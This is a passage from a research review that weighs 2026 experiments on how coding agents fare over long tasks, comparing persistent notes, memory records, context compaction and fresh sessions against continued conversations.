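Yang's paper builds a stage model around the same idea. A first attempt succeeds with probability p0, and every retry with the failed attempt still in context succeeds with a lower probability p1. The chance of success within K attempts is

p0 + (1 - p0)(1 - (1 - p1)^(K-1)).

Yang fitted this model to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks in one attempt and 81.2% in three, which gives p1 = 0.113. The fit is almost exact because Yang chose p1 to match the 81.2% figure. Differences in task difficulty would produce the same shortfall without any contamination, as the USEagent results show. Yang concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps, but this conclusion follows from the assumption that p1 is below p0 and ignores anything useful the agent learned from the failure.

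### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

In the stage model, the agent is equally likely to fail at every stage. Ord (2025) proposed a continuous version in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using data from METR, a research organization that measures AI agents on tasks timed with human professionals. Success fell with task length roughly as if each agent had a fixed chance of failing, or hazard, for every minute a human would need. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks.

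The account also predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. In the stage model, this corresponds to a success rate of p^N.

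Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change over time. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant hazard, and lower values mean a falling one. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If the hazard really fell within a task, an agent that had survived several hours would be less likely to fail in the next hour than one just starting, which would be a reason to let it continue.

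The curve doesn't establish this, because it averages over different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half four hours, with a constant hazard in each. The average success curve then implies a failure rate of 33% in the first hour but only 22% in the fourth, because most of the later successes are on the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of the kind fitted to METR's data can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

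Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, because their results agree more when tasks differ greatly. Zhao used repeated runs in METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard and some evidence of a rising one for leading models. These conclusions depend on the first steps of a long task being as hard as the same steps in a short one.

Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but only 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, and about half on gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So p can depend on the length of the whole task, even for its early stages.

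When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of the short task. This supports combining saved work with a fresh conversation, but only when the checkpoint is known to be correct. The experiment used small models without tools, and it doesn't show whether the shorter lists or the missing history lowered the error rate.

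### What experiments should find

If the stage model is broadly right, controlled experiments should show several patterns.

- Keeping the workspace should help most on tasks too long for one session, and very little on tasks the agent can finish and repair in one.
- Better tests should increase the benefit of kept work. An agent that inherits verified code should do better than one that inherits unchecked code, even with identical notes.
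- Clearing the conversation while keeping the files should help when the history is full of failed attempts and the files record what matters. It should hurt when important findings exist only in the conversation.
- Restarts from scratch should win when attempts at the same task vary widely and a reliable grader picks the best. When repeated attempts all fail, more restarts should add little.
- A stage should fail more often after an undetected fault than after a verified checkpoint. If the failure rate also rises after verified checkpoints within one long session, the conversation itself is a likely cause, provided the later stages are no harder.

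## What happens when experimenters add persistence to a scaffold?

Agents usually score higher when researchers add persistence to their scaffolds. But in most of the 2026 studies, the new scaffold also planned, tested or searched more than the old one, and it often used more tokens and time. The gains are hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens and how much time the baseline could use, and what else changed.

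### Code and test reports carried between loops

*Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest headline gain. Its scaffold starts an existing coding agent three times per loop, each time with a new conversation and a different role. A planner reads the specification and the previous test report, then sets at most three priorities. A developer changes the code. A tester examines a read-only copy of the result and records what works, what fails and what it couldn't confirm. The code and the test report pass to the next loop, so the scaffold is a chain of fresh sessions that keeps both workspace and notes.

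The researchers tried it on three agents, running GPT-5.5 in Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode and MiniMax-M3 in Pi. The tasks came from ProgramBench, GameCraft-Bench (in which agents build playable games from a description) and FrontierSWE (a mix of implementation, optimization and research problems). After three loops, scores were on average 52% higher than those of the same agents working alone.

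The agents working alone each made a single pass, so they had a much smaller token budget. On GameCraft-Bench, Codex used 2.6 million tokens per task in one pass and 8.4 million in three loops. On FrontierSWE, three loops used about 2.6 times as many tokens as one pass with Codex and 5.2 times as many with Pi.

The 52% is also an average of nine relative gains measured on different scales. The FrontierSWE gains are relative increases in win rate, the share of task-by-task comparisons that a system wins against the other systems and versions in the study. Pi's win rate rose from 35% to 64%, the largest of the nine gains at 83%. On ProgramBench, which includes delta, the share of hidden tests passed rose by 6, 12 and 17 percentage points for the three agents.

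Yan and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, with Codex and GPT-5.5 on 45 GameCraft-Bench tasks. After each pass, they told the plain agent to "continue developing and testing the current game."

| Passes or loops | Plain agent, told to continue | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 points, 2.6 million tokens | 59.7 points, 2.9 million tokens |
| 2 | 55.0 points, 4.6 million tokens | 64.8 points, 5.7 million tokens |
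| 3 | 58.2 points, 6.3 million tokens | 71.5 points, 8.4 million tokens |

The full scaffold scored higher throughout, and two of its loops beat three plain passes with fewer tokens. But 10.1 points of the final 13.3-point gap appeared in the first loop, before any code or test report had passed between loops. The tester can't have caused that early lead, because it starts only after the developer has finished. The likely causes are the written plan, the developer's more detailed instructions and some luck, since each task was run only once. Loops two and three then added 11.8 points, compared with 8.7 for plain continuation.

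The plain agent also kept its code, so the comparison can't show how much keeping code helps. It may have kept its conversation too, but the paper's descriptions differ. The main text describes one continued session, while the appendix describes new invocations that start from the latest code.

The ablations, which remove one part of the scaffold at a time, come closer to isolating persistence. When the developer started each loop with an empty workspace but the planner received the last test report, the final score was 63.7, which is 4.0 points above a single loop. When the developer inherited the code but the planner received no report, the score was 65.2, a gain of 5.5. Passing on both added 11.8 points, about two more than the separate gains combined. This fits the stage model's prediction that inherited work helps more when the agent has information about its faults, but such a small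 difference is weak evidence for it.

Restarting from an empty workspace also used a lot of tokens, 11.1 million per task. In another ablation, the scaffold kept the code but reused the first plan in every loop. It scored 63.4, slightly lower than when the planner wrote a new plan without seeing any test results. Reusing an old plan can evidently lower an agent's score even when the code is up to date.

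The full scaffold beat these reduced versions in 134 of 135 task-by-task comparisons, so the overall advantage is unlikely to be luck. The evidence from longer runs is weaker. On FrontierSWE, Codex's win rate rose from 39% at loop three to 73% at loop ten, but nearly all its opponents were other checkpoints from the same run. The increase shows that later versions tended to beat earlier ones, but not how much better they were. No plain agent received ten passes for comparison.

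### Long builds without a control

Yan and colleagues also had their scaffold build a first-person shooter over several days and 70 loops, using GPT-5.6 Sol. People intervened only to restore network or model access. The tester recorded 81 issues, and the agents had closed 65 of them by loop 70. Saved records made regressions visible but did not prevent them. Seventeen issues had to be reopened at some point because a later change broke something the tester had already verified.

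Genesis, the system in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), spreads the work over far more sessions. Each agent is responsible for one directory and works for a limited number of turns in its own copy of the repository. It can delegate parts of the job to agents in subdirectories. A parent agent reviews every change and accepts or rejects it. When a session ends, its conversation disappears, but later agents inherit the accepted code, the tests and "contracts", files that describe what each directory must provide.

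Genesis used DeepSeek V4 Flash to write a C compiler in about 220,000 lines of Rust, starting from an almost empty repository. This took 1,019 agent sessions over 123 hours and cost $44 in model charges. The researchers tested the compiler repeatedly on the same 100 randomly generated programs. At first 61 passed, and 93 passed after repairs. The other seven timed out even with Clang, an established compiler. All 93 still passed after a further revision.

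This study is a demonstration, since it had no arm without persistence. A version that kept nothing between sessions would have been a poor control, because no short session could write 220,000 lines. Better controls would have been a continued session with the same budget, or a chain of short sessions without the contracts. The operators also set milestones and started each new phase, so the system did not direct the whole project.

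In one part of the study, Huang and colleagues gave identical copies of a compiler built by GLM 5.2 agents to two groups of new agents, one running GLM 5.2 and the other DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both groups extended the compiler without seeing any earlier conversation. Because both inherited the full repository, this comparison tests the effect of changing the model and doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. It does show that the files were sufficient for new agents to take over the work, even when they ran a different model.

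### An archive for successive agents

*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to comparing a chain of fresh sessions with restarts from scratch. Its system, Engram, designs short algorithms for computer systems, such as one that finds the cheapest way to copy data between cloud regions. An agent forms a hypothesis, changes the code, runs a simulation and studies the results. When it finishes, it saves its code, logs and scores in an archive. It also adds a summary to a shared "research digest", covering what it tried, what it learned, what failed and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty conversation, reads the digest and looks up details in the archive as needed.

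The closest baseline is Glia, whose agents can experiment just as freely. Glia runs four attempts that share nothing and keeps the best result. Each comparison used the same model for both systems, normally OpenAI's o3. Every method had ten runs of 100 evaluations each.

Engram's algorithm for distributing requests among servers that run a language model reduced the mean response time to 23.9 seconds, compared with 25.7 for Glia's. On the cloud problem, Engram's best solution cost $622, compared with $626 for the best published human design. Engram beat the human designs on eight of nine problems. It beat OpenEvolve, a program that repeatedly mutates code and keeps high-scoring versions, on seven problems and tied with it on two.

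The 7% improvement in response time is modest, but the budget was more even than in the main Harness-of-Harness results. It still wasn't fully equal, because it counted evaluations rather than tokens, so Engram could read its archive without using any of the budget. The two systems also have different prompts and code, so the archive may not account for the whole improvement.

The chain did slightly better than independent restarts, even though restarts should do well on these problems because a simulator can reliably pick the best attempt. The chain also benefits from the simulator, because the scores in its archive are measurements. An agent rebuilding delta would have only its own judgments to record.

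Even Engram's digest can be wrong about why something failed. In the cloud experiments, two agents recorded a routing idea as ineffective, and a later agent tested it again before abandoning it. Karimi and colleagues encourage such checks because they keep one agent's mistaken conclusion from misleading all its successors, but agents then use some of their evaluations on old ideas.

### Records kept within one session

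StateHarness adds records to Claude Code without dividing the work among sessions. In the design that Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, describe, the agent maintains four records:

- its current problem and working hypothesis
- a log of findings, edits, tests and decisions
- connections between files that may need to change together
- procedures that have repeatedly failed.

The scaffold uses fixed rules to copy the most relevant entries into a short brief, which it shows the agent if the agent hasn't looked at it for a while. Both arms used Claude Sonnet 5.

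| Tasks | Measure | Claude Code | StateHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench | Chains of refactoring tasks completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Five long terminal tasks | Mean reward | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE | Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE | Previously passing tests broken | 16 | 23 |

Some of these differences come from very few tasks. The RefactorBench percentages exactly match 5 and 6 completed chains out of 17, so the gain would be a single chain. On the terminal tasks, about two-fifths of the improvement came from one task, whose reward rose from 0.639 to 0.929. The researchers left out the benchmark's sixth software task because it exceeded their budget.

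The two arms had no common limit on time or tokens. On RefactorBench, StateHarness took 38% longer than the other arm and used 29% more recorded tokens. On ChainSWE, it took 28% longer and used 42% more. The true difference in tokens is larger, because the counts leave out some of those used in StateHarness's diagnostic sessions.

These sessions are among several additions that have little to do with keeping records. When the agent seems stuck, a separately configured model reads the log and suggests a next step. Before certain edits, the scaffold searches the repository for code, tests and documentation that the change may affect. It also prompts the agent to run relevant tests before finishing. Zou and colleagues did not remove these parts one at a time.

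The search could explain much of the RefactorBench result. Success on the changes the tasks explicitly requested rose only from 94.6% to 95.9%, while success on the follow-up changes in other files rose from 87.0% to 95.4%. A search that lists the affected files during each edit might produce this pattern without any lasting record.

One of the paper's case studies has a similar problem. While fixing a bug in a database tool, plain Claude Code broke ten tests elsewhere. The StateHarness agent at first made a similarly broad change, but it ran more tests, found a failure and narrowed the fix. The researchers attribute this partly to information retained from earlier work. However, the scaffold had also told the agent to rerun tests covering the files it changed, and that instruction alone might have been enough for it to find the failure.

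On ChainSWE, the agent received all the bugs in a chain in one request and worked through them in one session, averaging five to six and a half minutes. It probably still had most of its conversation, so the experiment tests whether written records help alongside the conversation, not whether they can replace a lost one. Zou and colleagues state that they did not test transfer between sessions.

An agent may also record a problem without acting on it. On one terminal task, the StateHarness agent noted that its compression program had missed both targets and might need more calibration, then stopped without trying again. More elaborate state management can even do worse than none. LongHorizon-Harness, which coordinates fresh sessions through a manager and an auditor, fixed 32.5% of the ChainSWE bugs, fewer than plain Claude Code. LongHorizon-Harness also took more than seven times as long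 and broke 47 tests.

### Notes that go out of date

Saved notes can mislead an agent when the code has changed since it wrote them. Suppose the agent rebuilding delta records a failing test for line wrapping in hour two and fixes the problem in hour three. If it finds only the note about the failure in hour five, it may try to repair code that already works. An old note that a test passed could be worse, because the agent might not check a function it has since broken.

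*MemTrace* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent both mistakes. It stores each completed piece of work, such as an edit or a test result, in an unchangeable record that identifies the version of the repository and the files, functions and tests involved. One graph connects the records, for example to show that a repair replaced an earlier edit, and a second graph describes the current code. When the conversation grows too long, MemTrace replaces the detailed records in it with short references. It restores a record only if that record is relevant to the next step, still matches the code and has not been replaced by a newer one. Otherwise, the agent has to read the file or run the test again.

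The problem is common. In one analysis of 9,226 records, 57% referred to at least one file that the agent later changed. A change may affect another part of the file, so not all of those records became wrong, but the scaffold can't rely on them still being right.

Xu and colleagues tested MemTrace in both Codex and mini-SWE-agent, using DeepSeek V4 Flash with a 200,000-token context window. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks from 91 repositories, MemTrace raised the success rate from 35.4% to 56.6% in Codex and from 48.7% to 66.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Each comparison kept the model and underlying scaffold the same, so these are some of the clearest large gains from any memory system. The researchers also ran an ablation in Codex to see which parts of MemTrace mattered. SWE-EVO has 48 tasks based on the release histories of Python projects, and they used the 46 that passed the benchmark's validation.

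| What the agent had | DeepSWE tasks solved | SWE-EVO tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's own context management | 35.4% | 47.8% |
| Old tool outputs hidden, nothing stored | 34.5% | 65.2% |
| Stored records with a simple search | 32.1% | 65.2% |
| Stored records and the graph of the code | 34.5% | 65.2% |
| Stored records and the graph of past work | 44.2% | 69.6% |
| All of MemTrace | 56.6% | 69.6% |

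When the agent could only store records, its score on DeepSWE fell from 35.4% to 32.1%. That is a difference of about four tasks, too few to conclude that storage did harm. The score improved when the agent could also tell how the records related to one another and to the current code.

On SWE-EVO, stored records seem to have raised the success rate by 17 percentage points, but hiding old outputs reached the same rate without storing anything. Most of the gain may therefore have come from a less cluttered conversation. The complete system solved 32 tasks, compared with 30 when old outputs were simply hidden. Hiding outputs isn't a dependable alternative, though, because with mini-SWE-agent it reduced success on the same benchmark from 52.2% to 23.9%.

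None of the runs had a step limit. With Codex, MemTrace took 29% longer than the baseline on DeepSWE and 2.7 times as long on SWE-EVO, so extra work may account for some of the improvement. With mini-SWE-agent, MemTrace was faster than the baseline on both benchmarks, by 27% and 33%, so extra time is unlikely to explain the improvement there.

The mini-SWE-agent results have another possible explanation. The version that Rombaut studied crashed when its history outgrew the context window. In a set of 85 MemTrace runs, mini-SWE-agent refreshed its context about three times per run on average. If the baseline runs were similarly long and the newer version still crashed this way, some of those runs would have ended early, and any working form of compaction would have helped.

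### How much of the gain comes from avoiding overflow

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a small scaffold in which they could change one component without changing the main loop. They tested it with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and with Mistral Medium 3.5, on 500 GitHub issues from SWE-Bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. In all, they compared 176 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold settings.

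The baseline scaffold kept the full history and stopped with an error when it no longer fit in the context window. Of the other four versions, one deleted old tool outputs, one deleted them but let the model recall them, one summarized old messages, and one combined all of these techniques. The table shows each one's gain over the baseline in percentage points, averaged across the models.

| Context window | Gain on SWE-Bench Verified | Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
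|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The gain closely tracked how many baseline runs overflowed the context window. On SWE-Bench Verified, 79% of baseline runs overflowed with the smallest window and 9% with the largest. None of the runs with context management overflowed. The researchers also labeled the agents' actions turn by turn and found that context management let agents continue for longer but hardly changed how they worked. With the smallest window, most baseline runs ended while the agent was still looking for the relevant code.

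Longer runs cost more. With the smallest context window, runs of the largest Nemotron model cost $0.26 per SWE-Bench task without context management and between $1.25 and $2.70 with it. Spending therefore differs between the arms, but that difference is part of the effect, because a run that has crashed can't use the rest of its budget.

Letting the model recall deleted outputs brought no measurable benefit. Across 32 matched comparisons, recall did better in 15, worse in 14 and the same in three. In more than half of the settings that offered recall, the models never used it. Newer models may use such a tool more, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in Devoto and colleagues' experiment. MemTrace also depends less on the model calling a recall tool, because its scaffold restores records automatically after each refresh.

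Fan and colleagues tested one kind of persistent note on its own, a task plan that the scaffold stores outside the conversation and shows the model at every turn. On SWE-Bench Verified, the plan raised the smallest Nemotron model's success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%. The share of this model's runs that ended before it had edited a file fell from 69% to 28%. For the largest Nemotron model and Mistral, the plan cut costs by about 30%, mostly by reducing repeated checks after an edit, but success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points respectively.

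The finding that a plan lowers the cost of running strong models but doesn't improve their results seems to conflict with the first loop of Harness-of-Harness, where GPT-5.5 gained ten points. The tasks may explain the difference. A GitHub issue usually describes one specific fault, whereas a description of a whole game leaves the agent to decide what to build first and how much is enough.

The study has one run per task, and its models are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Its window sizes also don't give a general threshold, because the length of the job relative to the window is what matters. A window of 128,000 tokens was large enough for most of these tasks, but a ten-hour attempt at delta could overflow a window of a million. When a job doesn't fit, adding basic compaction may help more than any refinement of it.

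Even without overflow, the models solved fewer tasks with a small context window than with a large one. With the combined method and no overflow, the largest Nemotron model solved 55.6% of the SWE-Bench tasks with 32,000 tokens and 65.8% with 128,000. It probably lost information it needed or used up steps finding it again. Mistral's success rate was about five points lower with the smaller window, and the two smaller Nemotron models' rates were two to four points lower. Better notes could recover some of that loss, and could help more where the agent depends heavily on what it learned earlier.

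## When does a fresh start beat a continued session?

Most of the experiments so far added something to a scaffold. A more direct way to test whether a long conversation helps is to delete it partway through a job, leave the work in place and see whether the agent does better or worse. Several groups did this in 2026. The agent usually did better after the fresh start, at least for a while, but most groups tried it only after the old session had slowed down, so their results provide little evidence about clearing a conversation that is still going well.

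### The same code with and without the conversation

Lyu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the ten-hour delta job. They took the code from 8 to 12 hours into a continued session and compared resuming the conversation with switching to their chain of fresh sessions, which started a new session every three hours and kept the code and notes. Neither kind of run could stop early. They tested two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, on three tasks, for a total of six comparisons. The tasks were delta, lightningcss (a tool that shrinks web style sheets) and solar (a compiler for the Solidity programming language).

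The chain led over the first hour in all six comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about once in 64 times, so the early lead is probably real. But it was often tiny, such as the 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points on the hidden tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end, the chain was clearly ahead in only one comparison, delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. In the other five, the two methods finished close together.

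In that one comparison, the program passed 81.8% of the tests at the handover. The resumed session spent its first hour checking only syntax highlighting, the one item still open in its notes. Six hours later, the program still passed exactly the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a range of options, diffs and display styles, and got 10 to 20 more of the 949 tests to pass within half an hour. At a total cost of $153 each, the two chains of fresh sessions had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, while the resumed session was at 82.5%. The fresh sessions had the same notes, so the notes alone can't explain why the resumed session checked only syntax highlighting.

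Each setup had only one to three runs, so "close together" is hard to interpret. On delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, two chains gained 2.6 and 4.5 points over 12 hours, while continuing the original session gained 0.4 points in about eight hours. This might be a second case where the chain did better, but two runs of the same setup can differ by 3 to 8 points. The tasks also weren't a random sample. Lyu and colleagues chose delta because it had shown the lowest single-agent score and the largest gain from extra agents.

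A fresh session also rereads the full task at the start, which a resumed session doesn't. Some of the early lead could come from that reminder. The lead doesn't seem to come from more testing. In its last three hours on lightningcss, the old GPT-5.6 Sol session compared its program with the original 134 times, all in three areas. A fresh session made only 33 comparisons in its first three hours, and the two fresh sessions on that task still gained 1.6 and 3.5 points.

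A handover can accidentally lose state. Building a ProgramBench program overwrites the original, so the old session had saved a copy outside the workspace. Lyu and colleagues at first handed over only the workspace. In 4 of 11 handovers, the new session's first build destroyed the only copy it had, so the researchers had to rerun those sessions with the saved copy restored.

A separate handover shows how a fresh session can repair an old mistake. On solar, an agent that could delegate to other agents had added two error checks that rejected valid programs. It retested its work with stored one-line programs, which never triggered either check. The number of passing tests fell from a peak of 997 to 910, out of 1,978. Four new sessions then took over the code, and all four wrote their own longer test programs, ran into the first faulty check within 4 to 38 minutes and fixed it. The two that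 worked as single agents gained 8.5 points on average. In the stage model's terms, the new sessions were better at detecting faults because they didn't reuse the old tests.

The old session was not resumed for comparison, so it might have found the fault too. Lyu and colleagues also started new single agents from a version of delta that already passed 868 of its 949 tests, and those agents ended with 869 and 868.

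### Dropping the history on scored problems

Three other papers study fresh starts on problems where a program scores every attempt and the agent sees the result: *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026). They differ widely in how much a new session inherits.

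| Experiment | What a new session keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | All code and notes | The conversation |
| Cai and colleagues | The whole workspace | The conversation |
| Farahbakhsh and colleagues | A database of past ideas, candidates, scores and lessons, and any tools the agent wrote | The conversation |
| Tan and colleagues | The best candidate and its score | The conversation, all other candidates and their feedback |

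Tan and colleagues discard the most and also ran the cleanest comparison. The task was a programming contest problem, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, in which a program adds dots to a grid to complete rectangles. An agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 30 proposals, and by then its score had nearly stopped rising. The researchers ran the next 30 proposals from that saved state in two ways, three times each. They did the same with four agents working separately and with a team of four that could read one another's candidates.

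| Setup | Continue with the full history | Forget all but the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% gain for $6.66 | 4.5% gain for $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% gain for $27.51 | 7.0% gain for $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% gain for $24.67 | 9.2% gain for $15.32 |

The single agent gained nearly three times as much after forgetting, at about half the cost. At equal cost, the advantage would probably be larger. But all three repeats began from one saved state on one problem, so they don't show how often forgetting would help at other plateaus. The gains after forgetting also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points for the single agent and 6.9 for the team.

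The paper's larger headline figures are for teams. Over a full budget on four problems, a team of four agents that shared candidates and forgot three times beat a single agent by 22% on average and by 39% on the contest problem. No single agent used forgetting over the full budget, so the 22% doesn't measure what forgetting would do for one agent. The comparison of 4.5% with 1.6% does measure that, but only on one problem.

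### What changes as a session grows

Tan and colleagues also measured how the agents' behavior changed on the contest problem. Agents began with edits of around 100 lines. After about $4 of model use, the single agent was changing only a few lines at a time, and its reasoning had fallen to a third or less of its initial length.

This could mean that a good program needs only small changes. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both arms of the comparison from a saved state started from the same best program. Over the next ten proposals, the median edit was 40 lines after forgetting and 6 after continuing. The median proposal used 9,400 reasoning tokens after forgetting and 2,900 after continuing. Some of that extra reasoning was presumably the new agent working out what the program did. Both measures fell again as the new session grew, so the effect of one reset wears off.

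In a second problem, agents had to make a small program run in fewer clock cycles on a simulated processor. Single agents often stopped trying. They produced no new candidate in 532 of their 763 completed turns, and those turns used 66% of the money. In all but one of the 532, the agent read at most one file, changed nothing and declared that it had reached a plateau. One agent announced at 1,710 cycles that it had reached the practical limit, but it later reached 1,644, and the forgetting team reached 1,077. On the same problem, Farahbakhsh and colleagues' system reached 960 with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.

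In another session, the agent rejected a promising idea because of a mistaken estimate. It later corrected the estimate and worked through the details, but still decided not to try the idea because it seemed too complicated and risky.

Tan and colleagues removed the conversation and the old files together, so their experiment can't show which of the two held the agent back. Cai and colleagues cleared only the conversation. They gave every method the same compute on 11 problems and rescaled the scores so that each problem counted equally. A single continued run averaged 0.45 and a run with its conversation periodically cleared averaged 0.55, so clearing the conversation can help even when every file stays. They also tested branching the run into four continuations at intervals and keeping the best, which averaged 0.57 without clearing and 0.71 with it.

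Compaction didn't have the same effect. Cai and colleagues had a language model judge which programs took similar approaches. Each run mostly kept to variations on one approach, even though the scaffold periodically compacted the conversation. Eight independent runs on one problem ended with scores between 68.3 and 100. A summary is meant to preserve the agent's plans and reasons, so it will tend to preserve the agent's commitment to an approach too.

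### What is worth keeping

Farahbakhsh and colleagues' results are evidence that notes and records are useful, even if forgetting almost everything also works. Their agent ends its session when it detects that it has stalled, or when continuing a long conversation has become more expensive than starting again. After more than five candidates without an improvement, a reset raised both the chance of a new best score and the size of the improvement. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the agent chose when to reset and may have chosen moments when it had something new to try.

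They also ran a controlled test of what the new session inherits. They copied five runs at three points each, giving 15 pairs. Both sides of a pair started a fresh session from the same files and database, but on one side a second agent first read the old transcripts and wrote advice on how to search. With the advice, the new session beat the previous best score within two candidates in 73% of pairs, compared with 33% without it. After two more rounds, the side with the advice was ahead in 10 pairs, level in two and behind in three. The adviser was Claude Opus 4.6 and the working agent was the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so part of the benefit may come from the adviser being a stronger model.

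An old conversation can thus contain lessons worth extracting, even when the agent would do better without the conversation itself. But reading an inherited record costs money. Across eight sessions, a new agent spent an average of $4.10 before submitting its first candidate, and it made 1.4 times as many model calls when it had to read the same history from ordinary files instead of the database.

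An agent can also keep old habits through its notes after its conversation is cleared. In *Is this machine playing?*, Claude Opus 4.7 controlled a character on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. With compaction alone, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing, so the researchers added hourly resets. These cleared the conversation and restored the island but kept the agent's notes and programs. The paper says the resets helped but gives no figures.

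Even with hourly resets, some agents fell into a routine. One drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Each time, it read its list of earlier drawings and picked a shape that wasn't on it.

The notes both helped and hindered the agents. The researchers tested this by editing the notes and giving agents one-hour building tasks. One agent had discovered how to make extra blocks by throwing a rock. When the researchers erased every mention of the technique, the agent built an average of two towers instead of six. Another agent had written, incorrectly, that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them. When the researchers erased that belief, its towers became significantly taller. A reset can't remove a false belief recorded in the notes, because the agent reads it as an established fact in the next session.

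### Clearing the program's memory instead

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, did the reverse of the other experiments by keeping the conversation and clearing the running state. Their 68 data-analysis tasks each contain about 33 requests, and later requests depend on earlier results. The agent works in a Python session that holds its variables and tables. With GPT-5.4, the researchers cleared that session once, partway through each task. The agent could still read the whole conversation but had to rebuild any variables or tables it still needed.

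The reset helped slightly on tasks where the undisturbed run had answered up to 70% of the later requests correctly, but did substantial harm on tasks where that share was higher. Xu and colleagues conclude that clearing the environment removes errors from a bad run and useful results from a good one. This is plausible, since mistakes carried forward from earlier requests were the largest group of long-range errors in the benchmark.

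However, the grouping would produce some of this pattern even if the reset had no effect. The researchers grouped tasks by how well the undisturbed run did on certain requests, then measured the change on those same requests. A run that did badly partly through bad luck will tend to do better when repeated, and a lucky run will tend to do worse. That could easily account for the slight gains, though less easily for the large losses. A third run of each task, used only for the grouping, would remove the problem.

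The losses on good runs are still informative because the conversation contained the requests, the code and the answers, yet GPT-5.4 often couldn't rebuild the right state from it. For an agent rebuilding delta, most of the equivalent state is in files, which survive when a process ends. Work in notebooks, databases or long simulations depends much more on what is in memory.

### From independent attempts to inherited work

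An influential earlier result supports an even more complete fresh start. METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, gave human experts and AI agents seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. METR compared them at equal total time, which could go into one long attempt or several shorter ones, and counted the best result. Agents of that period gained little from working longer on one attempt, so they did best with many short ones, each started from scratch without the conversation, code or notes from earlier attempts. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high with 32.

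Agents can now make progress for much longer, and some of Cai and colleagues' runs lasted more than four days. On 13 problems, they compared one long run with four independent runs that each had a quarter of the budget. The best of the four scored higher than the long run on nine problems, lower on three and the same on one. Its average rescaled score was 0.54, compared with 0.47 for the long run. Splitting the budget still helped modestly, but it meant discarding three of the four runs on each problem.

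Their combined method, which periodically started four fresh sessions from the best workspace, averaged 0.78. Karimi and colleagues had also found that a chain of agents with an archive did slightly better than independent attempts. So the advantage of fresh attempts in 2024 seems to have come partly from starting a new session, which agents can do while keeping their code.

The combined method lost to the single long run on one problem, a cryptanalysis task, by 144.6 to 155.3. An uninterrupted run can therefore win even on a scored problem. Clearing the conversation may not have caused the loss, though, because the combined method also used part of its budget on branches that it later discarded.

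### Optimizing a score and building a program

Fresh starts had their clearest success on a problem that suits them unusually well. The agent had to produce a single contest program, and the scaffold used the score to decide which version to keep. That version contained most of what the agent had learned that still mattered. A new agent could read it, replace its central idea and quickly find out whether the change had worked. A bad experiment wasted only one proposal, because the scaffold still had the best version.

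One of the forgetting teams took advantage of this on the clock-cycle problem. Its best program needed 1,201 cycles, and recent improvements had saved only a few cycles each. After a reset, one agent tried a very different way of reading data. Its first version was slower, at 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the old program. The agent then borrowed a trick from another agent's code and reached 1,136 cycles. Without scores, it would have had much less reason to persist with an idea that at first made the program slower.

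Building delta differs from the contest problem because the scaffold gets no score from the hidden tests, so it can't easily tell which version to keep. The product is also thousands of lines of code for dozens of features, and it isn't always clear from the code why the agent did something or which behaviors it has already compared with the original. Throwing away old tests and notes would do more harm here than it did on the contest problem. Nobody has run Tan and colleagues' full form of forgetting on a program like this.

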